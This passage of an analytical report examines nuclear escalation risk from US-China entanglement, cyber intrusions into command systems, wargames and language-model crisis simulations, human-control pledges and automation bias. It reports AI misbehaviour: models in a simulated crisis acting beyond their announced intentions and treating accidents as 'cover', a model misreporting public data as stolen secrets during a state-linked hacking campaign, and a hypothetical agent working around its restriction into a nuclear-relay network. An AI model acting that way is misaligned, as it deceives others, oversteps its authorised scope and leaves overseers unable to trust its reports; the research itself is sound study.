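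In 2019, the Pentagon acknowledged that striking these dual-use missiles and command centres could pressure China's leaders to use their nuclear weapons before losing them. It did not commit to avoiding these targets, and a US commander whose ships were under missile attack would find it very hard not to strike them.

Submarines add to the problem because China's ballistic-missile submarines share bases with its attack submarines, and US forces hunting one type near Hainan island could easily sink the other. US forces also mix nuclear and conventional systems. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that the US Navy plans by 2032 to put a new nuclear cruise missile on attack submarines that also fire conventional ones. Chinese radar operators who saw a cruise missile leave the sea would then have to judge whether its warhead was nuclear,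 as US operators must with the DF-26.

### The intrusion at China's time service

On 19 October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an. The centre keeps and broadcasts China's standard time, which telephone networks, banks, power grids, transport and the armed forces depend on. Clocks that differ by a tiny fraction of a second can disrupt a communication network or make a navigation system give the wrong position.

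The ministry alleged that the NSA began by spying on staff members' phones in 2022 and entered the centre's computers in 2023. It said that between August 2023 and June 2024 the intruders used 42 specialised tools and tried to reach a high-precision ground-based timing system so that they could disable it later. A Chinese cybersecurity agency published a technical report on the same day.

Much less is known for certain, although the centre does exist and does what the ministry described. The NSA said that it neither confirms nor denies allegations about its operations, and the US embassy replied by accusing China of cyber intrusions. The ministry called its evidence irrefutable, but outside experts could not examine the centre's computers. It made the accusation 16 months after the last activity it described, during a trade dispute and less than two weeks before Presidents Trump and Xi met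 in South Korea. The timing was probably political, but the charge could still be true, since the NSA's job includes spying on foreign networks.

If the intrusion happened, Chinese officials still had to guess its purpose. The NSA might have wanted information about Chinese technology, or a path from the centre to more interesting networks. It might have been preparing to disrupt Chinese society or conventional forces in a war over Taiwan. A more worrying possibility is that the United States was preparing to attack Chinese satellites, which help to guide missiles and carry orders. China built the ground-based system partly to avoid depending entirely on satellites for accurate time, and an enemy planning to attack the satellites would want to disable that backup first. Nothing public connects the centre to nuclear command, but a Chinese officer looking for signs of a disarming attack could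 interpret the intrusion as part of one.

US officials have reasoned in a similar way about Chinese intruders. In February 2024, US agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, had entered American energy, water and transport networks to prepare for sabotage. Part of their argument was that those networks held little worth stealing. China denied the charge. By the same reasoning, an intrusion into a time service would look like preparation for sabotage, because a time service holds little secret information. This test would not help explain an intrusion into a nuclear command network, which both spies and saboteurs would have strong reasons to enter.

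China responded to the alleged intrusion with a public accusation, and no military crisis followed. The case shows that a victim has to guess what an intrusion means, but it provides no evidence that a wrong guess would lead to nuclear alerts. If Chinese technicians had found the same software in the second week of a war, while DF-26 launchers were being destroyed, the ministry would have had only days or hours to interpret it.

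### The dispute over entanglement

*Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, makes the best-known case that a US-Chinese war could go nuclear by this route. It examines what a US conventional campaign would do to China's missiles, submarines, air defences and command links. Talmadge argued that the danger would come partly from the physical threat to China's ability to retaliate and partly from wartime fear, which would lead Chinese leaders to interpret that threat pessimistically and suspect that the United States was trying to disarm them. They might then see limited nuclear use as the least bad choice, despite China's no-first-use pledge. Acton's work on entanglement reaches a similar conclusion.

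Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council disagreed in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), pointing out that nuclear powers have had dual-use aircraft and missiles since the early Cold War and that none has ever caused a nuclear exchange. A government that detects an incoming missile also has good reason to wait until it knows whether the warhead is nuclear. If its own forces can survive one explosion, it gains nothing by starting a nuclear war before then.

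Their argument works well for a single missile and a large, well-protected arsenal, but less well for attacks on command and warning systems, which reduce a government's ability to wait and find out. There is also little relevant historical evidence. Dual-use weapons have been common for 70 years, but the United States has never fought a conventional war on the territory of a nuclear-armed state.

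*Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2022), by the Chinese arms control scholar Wu Riqiang, tested Talmadge's argument against the details of China's forces. Wu estimated that enough of China's nuclear weapons would survive a conventional campaign not aimed at them. The campaign might damage the command system, but leaders would probably keep at least emergency contact with their forces. The system is also highly centralised and prioritises preventing unauthorised launches, so a brigade that lost contact would be unlikely to fire. Wu judged the risk of inadvertent escalation extremely low but did not rule it out.

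China's build-up since then has strengthened part of Wu's case, because a state with 1,000 warheads can lose some without fearing for its deterrent. But launch on warning weakens another part. A force that can fire within minutes relies more on sensors and fast communications, which a conventional campaign or a cyber attack could disrupt, and gives leaders less time to notice a mistake. Wu's estimate also assumes that the United States would not try to find China's mobile nuclear missiles. Chinese leaders would have to believe this too, and US plans for damage limitation give them reason to doubt it.

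The Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* (2017), which Acton edited, asked Russian and Chinese authors for their views. Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov wrote that Russian military thinkers expect a war with NATO to open with a conventional air and space attack that would soon hit nuclear forces and their command, and they regarded the risk of escalation as real. Tong Zhao and Li Bin thought that their Chinese colleagues underestimated that risk. Chinese experts worried a great deal about a deliberate US attack on China's deterrent but gave little thought to how either side could cause a nuclear crisis by mistake.

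These chapters are evidence that entanglement is not just an American theory, though they were written by independent scholars who do not speak for the officers who would interpret an attack. They also suggest why the danger could be greater than Chinese calm implies. A planner who expects nuclear escalation only from a deliberate decision will not check whether a satellite also supports nuclear forces.

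Cunningham and Fravel found the same confidence in *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), a study based on Chinese writings and interviews. Chinese strategists tended to believe that a conventional war with the United States would stay conventional, but that no one could control a nuclear war once it had begun. American experts tended to worry more about a conventional war turning nuclear by accident or misjudgement, and to be more hopeful that nuclear use could stay limited. In a war, Chinese commanders might therefore attack US warning satellites without expecting a nuclear reply, and a US president might answer with one small nuclear weapon, expecting China to stop. The limited nuclear options that Colby wants to add in 2026 would make that reply easier to choose, but they would not change Chinese strategists' expectation that a nuclear war could not be controlled.

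## Simulated crises: how people and language models respond

Predictions about how Chinese or American leaders would behave in a war rest largely on what strategists write in peacetime. There is no public record of a government discovering a cyber attack on its nuclear command during a war, so researchers have simulated such crises and recorded how people respond. They have also begun to run crisis simulations with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text. Armed forces are starting to use these models to analyse intelligence and suggest options.

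### Players with a way into the enemy's nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, report on a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. They ran it online, at US universities, naval colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory, and in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Roughly one in six described themselves as nuclear experts, and a similar share as cyber experts.

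Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which disputes a region inside its own borders with an equally strong neighbour, "Other State". Both countries have nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. In the first scenario the neighbour stirs up an uprising, declares that it now rules the region, and says it will defend its territory by any means, including nuclear ones. In the second it invades and readies its nuclear forces, and the players learn that it is considering using them first. After each scenario the team wrote a plan, choosing from 16 kinds of action, and every player filled in a survey.

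The researchers assigned teams at random to four groups. One group learned that Our State's hackers had access to the neighbour's NC3 and could very probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, though for an unknown length of time. Another learned that the neighbour had the same access to Our State's NC3, and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. A third had both the access and the weakness, and the fourth had neither. The researchers made the access more powerful than real access would probably be, because if even that made no difference, weaker access would not either.

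If fear of losing control of their weapons drives leaders to fire early, the teams with only the weakness should have been the most dangerous. They were among the most restrained:

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the enemy's NC3 only | 41% | 21% |
| Both access and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness in its own NC3 only | 28% | 0% |
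| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 81% of teams put their nuclear forces on alert, and teams that had only the weakness were the least likely to do so.

Few teams used nuclear weapons, so the percentages in the last column are based on small numbers. If the groups were about equal in size, 21% and 11% correspond to about six teams and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference between teams with and without access is less likely to be due to chance. If access had made no difference, the probability that all nine teams that used nuclear weapons would come from the half with access would be 0.5^9, or about one in 500.

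The surveys help explain the restraint. Among players whose team had only the weakness, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. Some thought their weapons might not work, and one doubted that the country still had a real deterrent. These players reasoned much as Lindsay had suggested a leader might, deciding to settle after finding the command system failing.

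Access made teams more likely to attack the neighbour's NC3. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with access alone did so, as did 92% of those with both access and a weakness. Just over 30% of the teams without access also included such an attack in their plans, although nothing in their briefing suggested that it was possible. Schneider and colleagues also found 43 plans that described an attempt to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 relied on the cyber attack alone, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and four did not use it.

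Many players chose the cyber attack because they considered it covert, perhaps deniable, and therefore less escalatory than a bomb. Their neighbour was preparing its nuclear forces at the time. If its officers had lost their launch links, they would have had good reason to expect a nuclear strike next, whatever the team intended. A few teams held back for fear of retaliation or unintended effects. The rest judged the attack by how it looked to them, which is the kind of error that produces inadvertent escalation.

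The weakness had a more dangerous effect on command arrangements. Many teams planned to delegate or automate launch authority to protect their ability to retaliate. At a session in November 2018, one team with both access and a weakness gave lower-level commanders authority to launch after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to tell the neighbour so. This was almost four years before North Korea published its automatic-strike clause. The paper gives no count of such plans, but they show that people with no connection to North Korea can arrive at the same solution within a couple of hours.

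### How much a wargame can show

Players face no real consequences, so a bored one might start a nuclear war to see what happens. That should increase nuclear use, yet 91% of the teams avoided it even after an invasion. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" by teammates for pressing to use the arsenal. The lack of consequences is a bigger problem for the findings on delegation, because a team can give its commanders launch authority in a game without having to worry about how a tired officer would use it.

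Schneider and colleagues reply that a group arguing over a detailed scenario for three hours becomes absorbed in it. They cite Thomas Schelling, a strategist who helped develop such games during the Cold War and recalled that players came to see a game as something that could be real. They also gave the same scenario to survey respondents, 73% of whom answered factual questions about it correctly, compared with 97.5% of the players. This shows that the players paid attention, but not that they felt fear.

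A more serious limitation is that nobody played the neighbour. Each team made one plan per scenario and never saw a response, so a team that attacked the neighbour's NC3 did not find out whether the neighbour would launch, back down or fail to notice. The teams with a weakness learned of it from an intelligence report, and none had to decide what to do after a missile brigade stopped answering, as Kim did in the invented Korean crisis. The experiment therefore tested how teams acted when they feared that an attack was possible. Use-or-lose pressure might be much stronger once an attack seemed to have begun.

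### Equal damage by different means

Some Americans share the players' belief that a cyber attack is milder than a bomb. In survey experiments for *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described attacks that did the same damage by different means and asked how the United States should respond. Respondents were considerably more reluctant to escalate after a cyber attack than after a conventional or nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider concluded that the means of attack creates a firebreak, a line at which people tend to stop escalating.

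The 2018 US clause makes no such distinction between means. If presidents share the public's reluctance, a threat to answer a crippling cyber attack with nuclear weapons is less believable than the text suggests. But the respondents knew how much damage the attack had done, while an officer who finds an intruder in a warning network does not. The firebreak may be much weaker in that case, since the main harm may be that the network will miss the next attack.

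Surveys can also exaggerate an effect. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares a survey experiment with an experimental wargame called SIGNAL, using scenarios about military bases, cyber operations and nuclear threats. In the survey, the presence of "tailored" nuclear weapons (those designed for limited use) made escalation more likely, but the effect was weaker in the wargame. Kreps and Schneider's result may likewise be smaller among people who have to argue with colleagues and face an opponent.

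### Language models as national leaders

Work on language models in such crises starts from two 2024 studies. Rivera and colleagues let models run fictional nations, most of which escalated, often suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same US-Chinese crisis, without nuclear options, and found that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

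Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used three newer language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. The two sides were fictional powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had a larger army, 347 warheads and a command system with unspecified vulnerabilities.

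On each turn, a model assessed the crisis in writing, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score, such as 450 for tactical nuclear use, 850 for a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the options. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model that the change was an accident.

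| Model | Games at 450 or above | Games at 850 or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule turned a less severe choice into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or nuclear use, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

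The widely reported figure from this study was 95%. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported it as the share of games with nuclear use, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used it for nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats. The paper contains both figures, but the one for nuclear use is doubtful. It counts every game in which a side reached 450 or more on the study's scale, and threatening a strategic attack scores 850. A model that jumped straight to that threat would therefore count as having used tactical weapons. In one game, Claude favoured the threat in its written reasoning because it meant "staying below actual nuclear use". The true share of games with nuclear explosions may be lower than 95%, though it was clearly high.

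### Deadlines, bluffs and accidents

GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won more often when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models, and its escalation typically peaked at 175, a form of nuclear posturing. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and its typical peak rose to 900. In one game, it mostly showed restraint for 18 turns. On the 19th, facing defeat at turn 20, it chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned this into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would make only a conventional move, citing its record of not carrying out its threats.

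Gemini's forecast shows the risk of inferring an opponent's threshold for escalation from its past restraint, as an attacker might do from Operation Spider Web. GPT-5.2's behavior over eighteen turns showed its threshold while it still had time to recover, but that threshold changed once time ran out.

Claude also misled its opponents, but in a different way. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it went further than announced in 60–70% of its moves. Payne told Axios he was surprised by how easily the models grasped the possibilities of deception.

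Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. In several, the model responsible treated its opponent's misunderstanding of the accident as an advantage. Claude wrote that its unexplained accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing, and Gemini planned to exploit its new reputation for recklessness. A government that launched something by mistake would be expected to want its enemy to know it was a mistake, and India admitted that its 2022 BrahMos launch was an accident.

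It is uncertain whether these written reasons explain the models' choices. Payne had each model write its assessment before it chose, and some patterns match. Claude, for example, described all-out war as a line it would not cross, and never crossed it. But without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its position as deteriorating and then did little about it. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was reluctant to escalate because people had rewarded it in training for answers they considered harmless, and that a deadline overrode this reluctance. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that explanation.

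### Rules that reward escalation

A model might escalate in this game simply because the rules reward it. On each turn, the side that chose the higher level of escalation gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' levels, and a side that gained enough won outright. A side that conceded anything would normally lose territory. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. In a real crisis, each leader would also have to consider millions of deaths at home, which the territorial score leaves out.

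The prompts also encouraged escalation. They described the leader of the weaker nuclear power as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, and told the other side that this leader's appetite for risk was dangerously high. In some scenarios, the attacker was also told that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude quoted that phrase when explaining an escalation.

Payne also answers the criticism that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. He argues that a recognisable setting lets a model use what it has learned about nuclear crises, that each model played both sides, and that the three models behaved very differently under the same descriptions. Those differences are good evidence against the claim that the prompts determined everything, but the rules may still have raised the level of violence for all three models. Running the same games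 with a score that penalised nuclear use would test this. Until someone does, the differences between models are better evidence than the overall rate.

The deadline result has a similar weakness, which Payne acknowledges. Deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effect of the time limit cannot be fully separated from that of the scenario. There were also only 21 games.

Newer models have since replaced all three, as Payne expected, but an earlier study gives some reason to think that their differences outlast one generation. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran earlier models through almost 32,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, a simple game of cooperation and betrayal. Google's model played ruthlessly, OpenAI's cooperated even when this hurt its results, and Anthropic's was flexible, much as in the nuclear games. However, the rates at which the 2026 models used tactical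 nuclear weapons may not hold for their successors.

### Language models as advisers

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the think tank CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, asked models for advice instead of having them run a country. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Each escalation scenario ends with five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The researchers inserted the names of different countries, with and without extra sentences that stressed the danger, and gave every version to eight models five times each, which produced about 380,000 answers.

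Because there is no correct answer to score against, the main measure is the nuclear-option rate, the share of escalation answers that recommend threatening or using nuclear weapons.

| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Same answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |
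| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |

The models almost never recommended nuclear use but recommended nuclear threats fairly often. Jensen and colleagues worry that advisory software that readily proposes such threats could make them seem more normal.

The last column may matter more to anyone who wants to rely on these models. On 24% of the escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Officers who separately put such a question to the same model could get contradictory advice and have no way of telling which answer to trust. Consistency does not prove good judgement either, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

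Wording that added pressure had less effect than Payne's deadlines. Adding one sentence about a threat to the country's survival and another that brought up a strategic nuclear strike increased GPT-5.2's nuclear-option rate by 4.2 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 8.3. Five of the eight models showed no significant change.

The fixed list of options could have forced models into answers they would not otherwise give. To test this, Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Across all subjects, only one of the 40 alternatives the models proposed had a nuclear element, and most resembled an option already on the list. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it is unknown whether generals would recommend a nuclear threat more or less often than GLM.

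### North Korea in the benchmark

In the benchmark, the eight models' average nuclear-option rate was 31% when they advised North Korea, the newest nuclear state, compared with 20% for Pakistan, 17% for Russia and 10% for the United States. GLM's rate for North Korea was 55%. Every model except Claude chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

The country's name caused this difference, because the rest of the text was the same. North Korea and Pakistan threaten early nuclear use, so advice based on their doctrines might reasonably include it. When the researchers reviewed a small sample of answers, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its no-first-use pledge. But the models were also trained on decades of foreign commentary that portrays North Korea as reckless, and the benchmark cannot separate the two influences. It measures the models' associations with North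 Korea, which may have little to do with what Kim would decide.

The association could still do harm if it affected models' forecasts as well as their advice, which the benchmark did not test. A South Korean analyst who asked a model about launchers leaving their garrison might then get a more alarming answer than the same movement would produce for another country, and under Kill Chain that answer would be a reason to strike.

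In one published scenario, which resembles Acton's crisis instability, conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal and the model must advise the state's leaders. In the printed example, China has attacked the United States, and Gemini recommends a nuclear threat. Half of the American arsenal is still well over a thousand warheads, while half of North Korea's would be 30 to 50. The scenario text gives no numbers, so the model has to recall this difference or ignore it.

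The benchmark also includes questions about whether countries without nuclear weapons should build them. Models advised against it in about 99% of answers. The figure for Iran was 95%, but the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

### The missing case of a small arsenal

The two games provide less evidence about weak states. Schneider and colleagues made both countries equal so that the cyber briefings would be the only difference between teams. They asked players how their plans would change against a stronger or weaker enemy, and at least 40% said they would do more in cyberspace in either case. Indian and Pakistani experts played the first scenario at a session in Thailand, but the paper does not report their choices separately. In Payne's game, the weaker nuclear power has 347 warheads, more than three times the highest estimate for North Korea.

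This gap matters because the most reassuring finding, that players with a weakness in their NC3 became cautious, may depend on it. Those players also had nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider criticizes the field for relying too much on unfounded assumptions about how leaders would react, but no experiment supports the paper's own warning that a small nudge could make North Korea escalate. In a closer test, some teams would have ten warheads and one command channel, learn halfway through a war that the channel had gone silent, and face an enemy played by another team.

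### From playing a leader to advising one

GPT-5.2 was tested in both language-model studies. As a national leader in Payne's game, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in 64% of its games. As an adviser in the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than one answer in 10,000. Much of this gap comes from the set-up. A game offers many chances to escalate, against an opponent who is also escalating and with scoring that rewards escalation, while each benchmark answer responds to a single, separate question. An armed force that tested a model only with single questions could conclude that it was safe, and then use it through a long crisis in which each answer became part of the next prompt.

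Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let a language model make nuclear decisions, and defends the research as preparation for models that will assess escalation or help choose targets. In those roles, the outcome depends on what a human does with the model's advice. A cautious president might ignore a recommendation to make a nuclear threat, but a tired one might accept it because of automation bias.

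Neither study included a human decision-maker. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for experimental wargames to measure how AI influences people making hard decisions. It cites an Institute for Security and Technology exercise on AI in nuclear command as an early step, though not strictly an experiment. The game that Schneider and colleagues built could easily be adapted to do this by giving half the teams a language model's recommendation with their briefing and comparing the two groups' plans.

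## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear use

No government has announced a plan to let software order a nuclear launch, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control over nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the wording of these pledges, which differ a good deal in scope.

| Date | Who | What humans are to control |
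|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom | Its nuclear weapons, "at all times", through political leaders |
| July 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US Congress (section 1638) | The carrying out of the president's decisions on nuclear use |
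| 2025 | Pakistan | Decisions on nuclear use, as a principle it supports |
| November 2025 | China | All relevant weapons systems, with "ultimate responsibility" resting on people |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| 2026 | Russia | The nuclear field, where human judgement is to be "decisive" |
| May 2026 | United States | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |

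The three Western powers made their joint promise in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and intelligence that reach a leader before the decision. Presidents Biden and Xi left that part out when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Lima statement therefore covers much less than the 2022 paper, though *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) describes it as an echo of that paper.

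Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Taken alone, it would let software shape everything the president saw before making that decision. The Trump administration's report for the 2026 NPT review conference restored the word "informing" and promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", but it left out the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to". The 2022 text requires a human to take part in each critical action, while one person somewhere in the chain might satisfy the 2026 text. The drafters may not have intended any change.

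Russia told the UN in 2024 that human control was an important constraint on AI-enabled weapons, but it opposed writing "meaningful human control" into agreements because international law does not define the term. Pakistan urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse human control but did not describe its own arrangements. In 2024 it also joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the Blueprint for Action from a summit on military AI in South Korea. The Blueprint repeats the broad wording of 2022.

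Israel and North Korea are missing from the list. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly make a pledge about who controls them. North Korea has published a law under which a nuclear strike follows "automatically" if an attack endangers its command system.

### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), the first on AI in nuclear command. The resolution, which is not binding, "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that contain AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

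The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The committee vote on 6 November had been 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

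Britain, France and the United States had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, and the resolution's preamble quotes their promise. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that the three objected because the text left out how AI could benefit nuclear command. China gave a similar reason for abstaining. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear powers had done so among themselves. Pakistan complained that the resolution covered only NC3 and left out other risks from combining AI and nuclear weapons. It also objected that the text did not account for differences in how nuclear states run their command systems and how much they disclose about them.

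A broader resolution on military AI passed the same committee by 166 to 5. It led to the first meeting on the subject under UN auspices, an informal exchange in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026 (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). On 4 December 2026, the 75 states committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nine nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine boycotted the conference.

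Mennesson and Harjani think that four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT voted no because even a non-binding text creates expectations. That is plausible, and suggests that these governments distinguish between keeping humans in charge of a launch and keeping them in charge of the whole system behind it.

### What a human in the loop does not cover

The phrase "in the loop" comes from US policy on autonomous weapons. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a human is in the loop if a weapon cannot attack a target until an operator has selected and authorised it. A human "on the loop" can stop an attack, but the weapon does not need permission to begin one. Neither definition addresses the quality of the operator's information. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found that states had no shared understanding of these terms or of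 "human control".

The pledges only partly cover early warning and decision support. The broad Western wording covers actions "critical to informing" a decision, but no government has published a list of the actions it considers critical. A program that recommends a nuclear strike would surely count, but one that translates intercepted messages for an analyst who does not brief the president directly might not.

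SIPRI sorts decision-support systems by function. Descriptive systems organise data into a picture, predictive ones estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive ones recommend what to do. Descriptive systems can influence a decision as much as prescriptive systems if they mark a doubtful contact on the map with the same symbol as a confirmed one. Officials worry most about prescriptive systems, however, and nobody would describe the choice of a map symbol as a machine taking part in the decision.

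The pledges also do not clearly cover what a nuclear weapon does after it leaves port. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. If Russian commanders sent one to sea during a crisis before deciding whether to use it, human control would depend on a communication link to a vehicle deep under water.

The pledges also leave a much larger gap, which is AI in conventional forces. Software that finds mobile launchers is not part of a nuclear command system, so an air force could use it to track every missile brigade in North Korea without its government breaking any pledge in the table. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns of autonomous weapons that attack nuclear infrastructure and says India launched such an attack in 2025, which overstates what is known about the drone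 at Kirana Hills. By General Chauhan's account, the drone was looking for radars. Even if it had hit a weapons store, India would not have broken any pledge on AI, because no Indian nuclear weapon was involved.

### Automation bias

Automation bias tends to grow as a machine becomes more reliable, and it has affected armed forces for decades. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile diving at the battery, and a human authorised the shot. British investigators found that the operators had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

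The standard example of a person overruling a warning system is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. He correctly reported a false alarm because he judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles, ground radars showed nothing, and he did not trust the new satellite system. The system's poor reputation therefore helped prevent a mistake, though this is less often noticed. An officer has less reason to doubt a false warning from software that has been correct for ten years.

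An error could lead to a launch even with people involved at every stage. In an invented example, a program wrongly labels some heat signatures as missile launches. A second program, which combines data from several sources, treats the label as independent confirmation of a suspicious radar track and raises its estimate that an attack is under way. A language model then writes a one-page summary that leaves out the uncertainty. The duty officer approves the summary, a general recommends retaliation, and the president, with perhaps eight minutes left, agrees. All three could have said no, but none of them saw the original signals. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly describes the worst case as a false conclusion that appears accurate. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) reports a warning from John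 Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, that AI which fuses data in this way "may create false confidence".

SIPRI recommends several layers of human authorisation for nuclear use. It notes that some states, possibly including China, require a group to approve it, while in the United States, Russia and France the leader decides alone. Adding people reduces the risk of acting on a false warning only if they have different information, so the safety of a group decision depends a good deal on who briefs the group. Suppose each official would wrongly accept a false warning one time in ten. If three officials judge from separate evidence, all three would accept it one time in a thousand. If they all read the same summary and find the same sentence convincing, the figure could be close to one in ten.

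### AI agents in cyber operations

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through many steps and chooses the steps itself. Intelligence services have obvious uses for such programs. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few decisions in each campaign. It sometimes reported public information to its operators as secret information it had obtained. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* cites a September 2026 Anthropic report with evidence of states and other groups trying to use advanced AI for cyber, influence and military-related activities.

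An agent could also go further than its operators intended. Because it chooses its own steps, it might work around a restriction, and the operators might not find out until they read its records. Claude's mistaken reports in the 2025 campaign suggest that an agent's own summary would be a poor substitute for those records.

In a hypothetical case, a US cyber unit orders an AI agent to map the network behind an enemy's air defences and to stay out of anything that serves nuclear forces. During a crisis, the agent works around that restriction and enters a machine that also relays messages to a missile brigade. The enemy's technicians find the intrusion, and their government calls Washington on the hotline. US officials ask the cyber unit, which has not yet read the agent's records, and reply in good faith that the United States has not entered any nuclear network. The enemy, which has evidence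 of the intrusion, concludes that they are lying. With human hackers, somebody on the American side would at least have known which machines they had entered.

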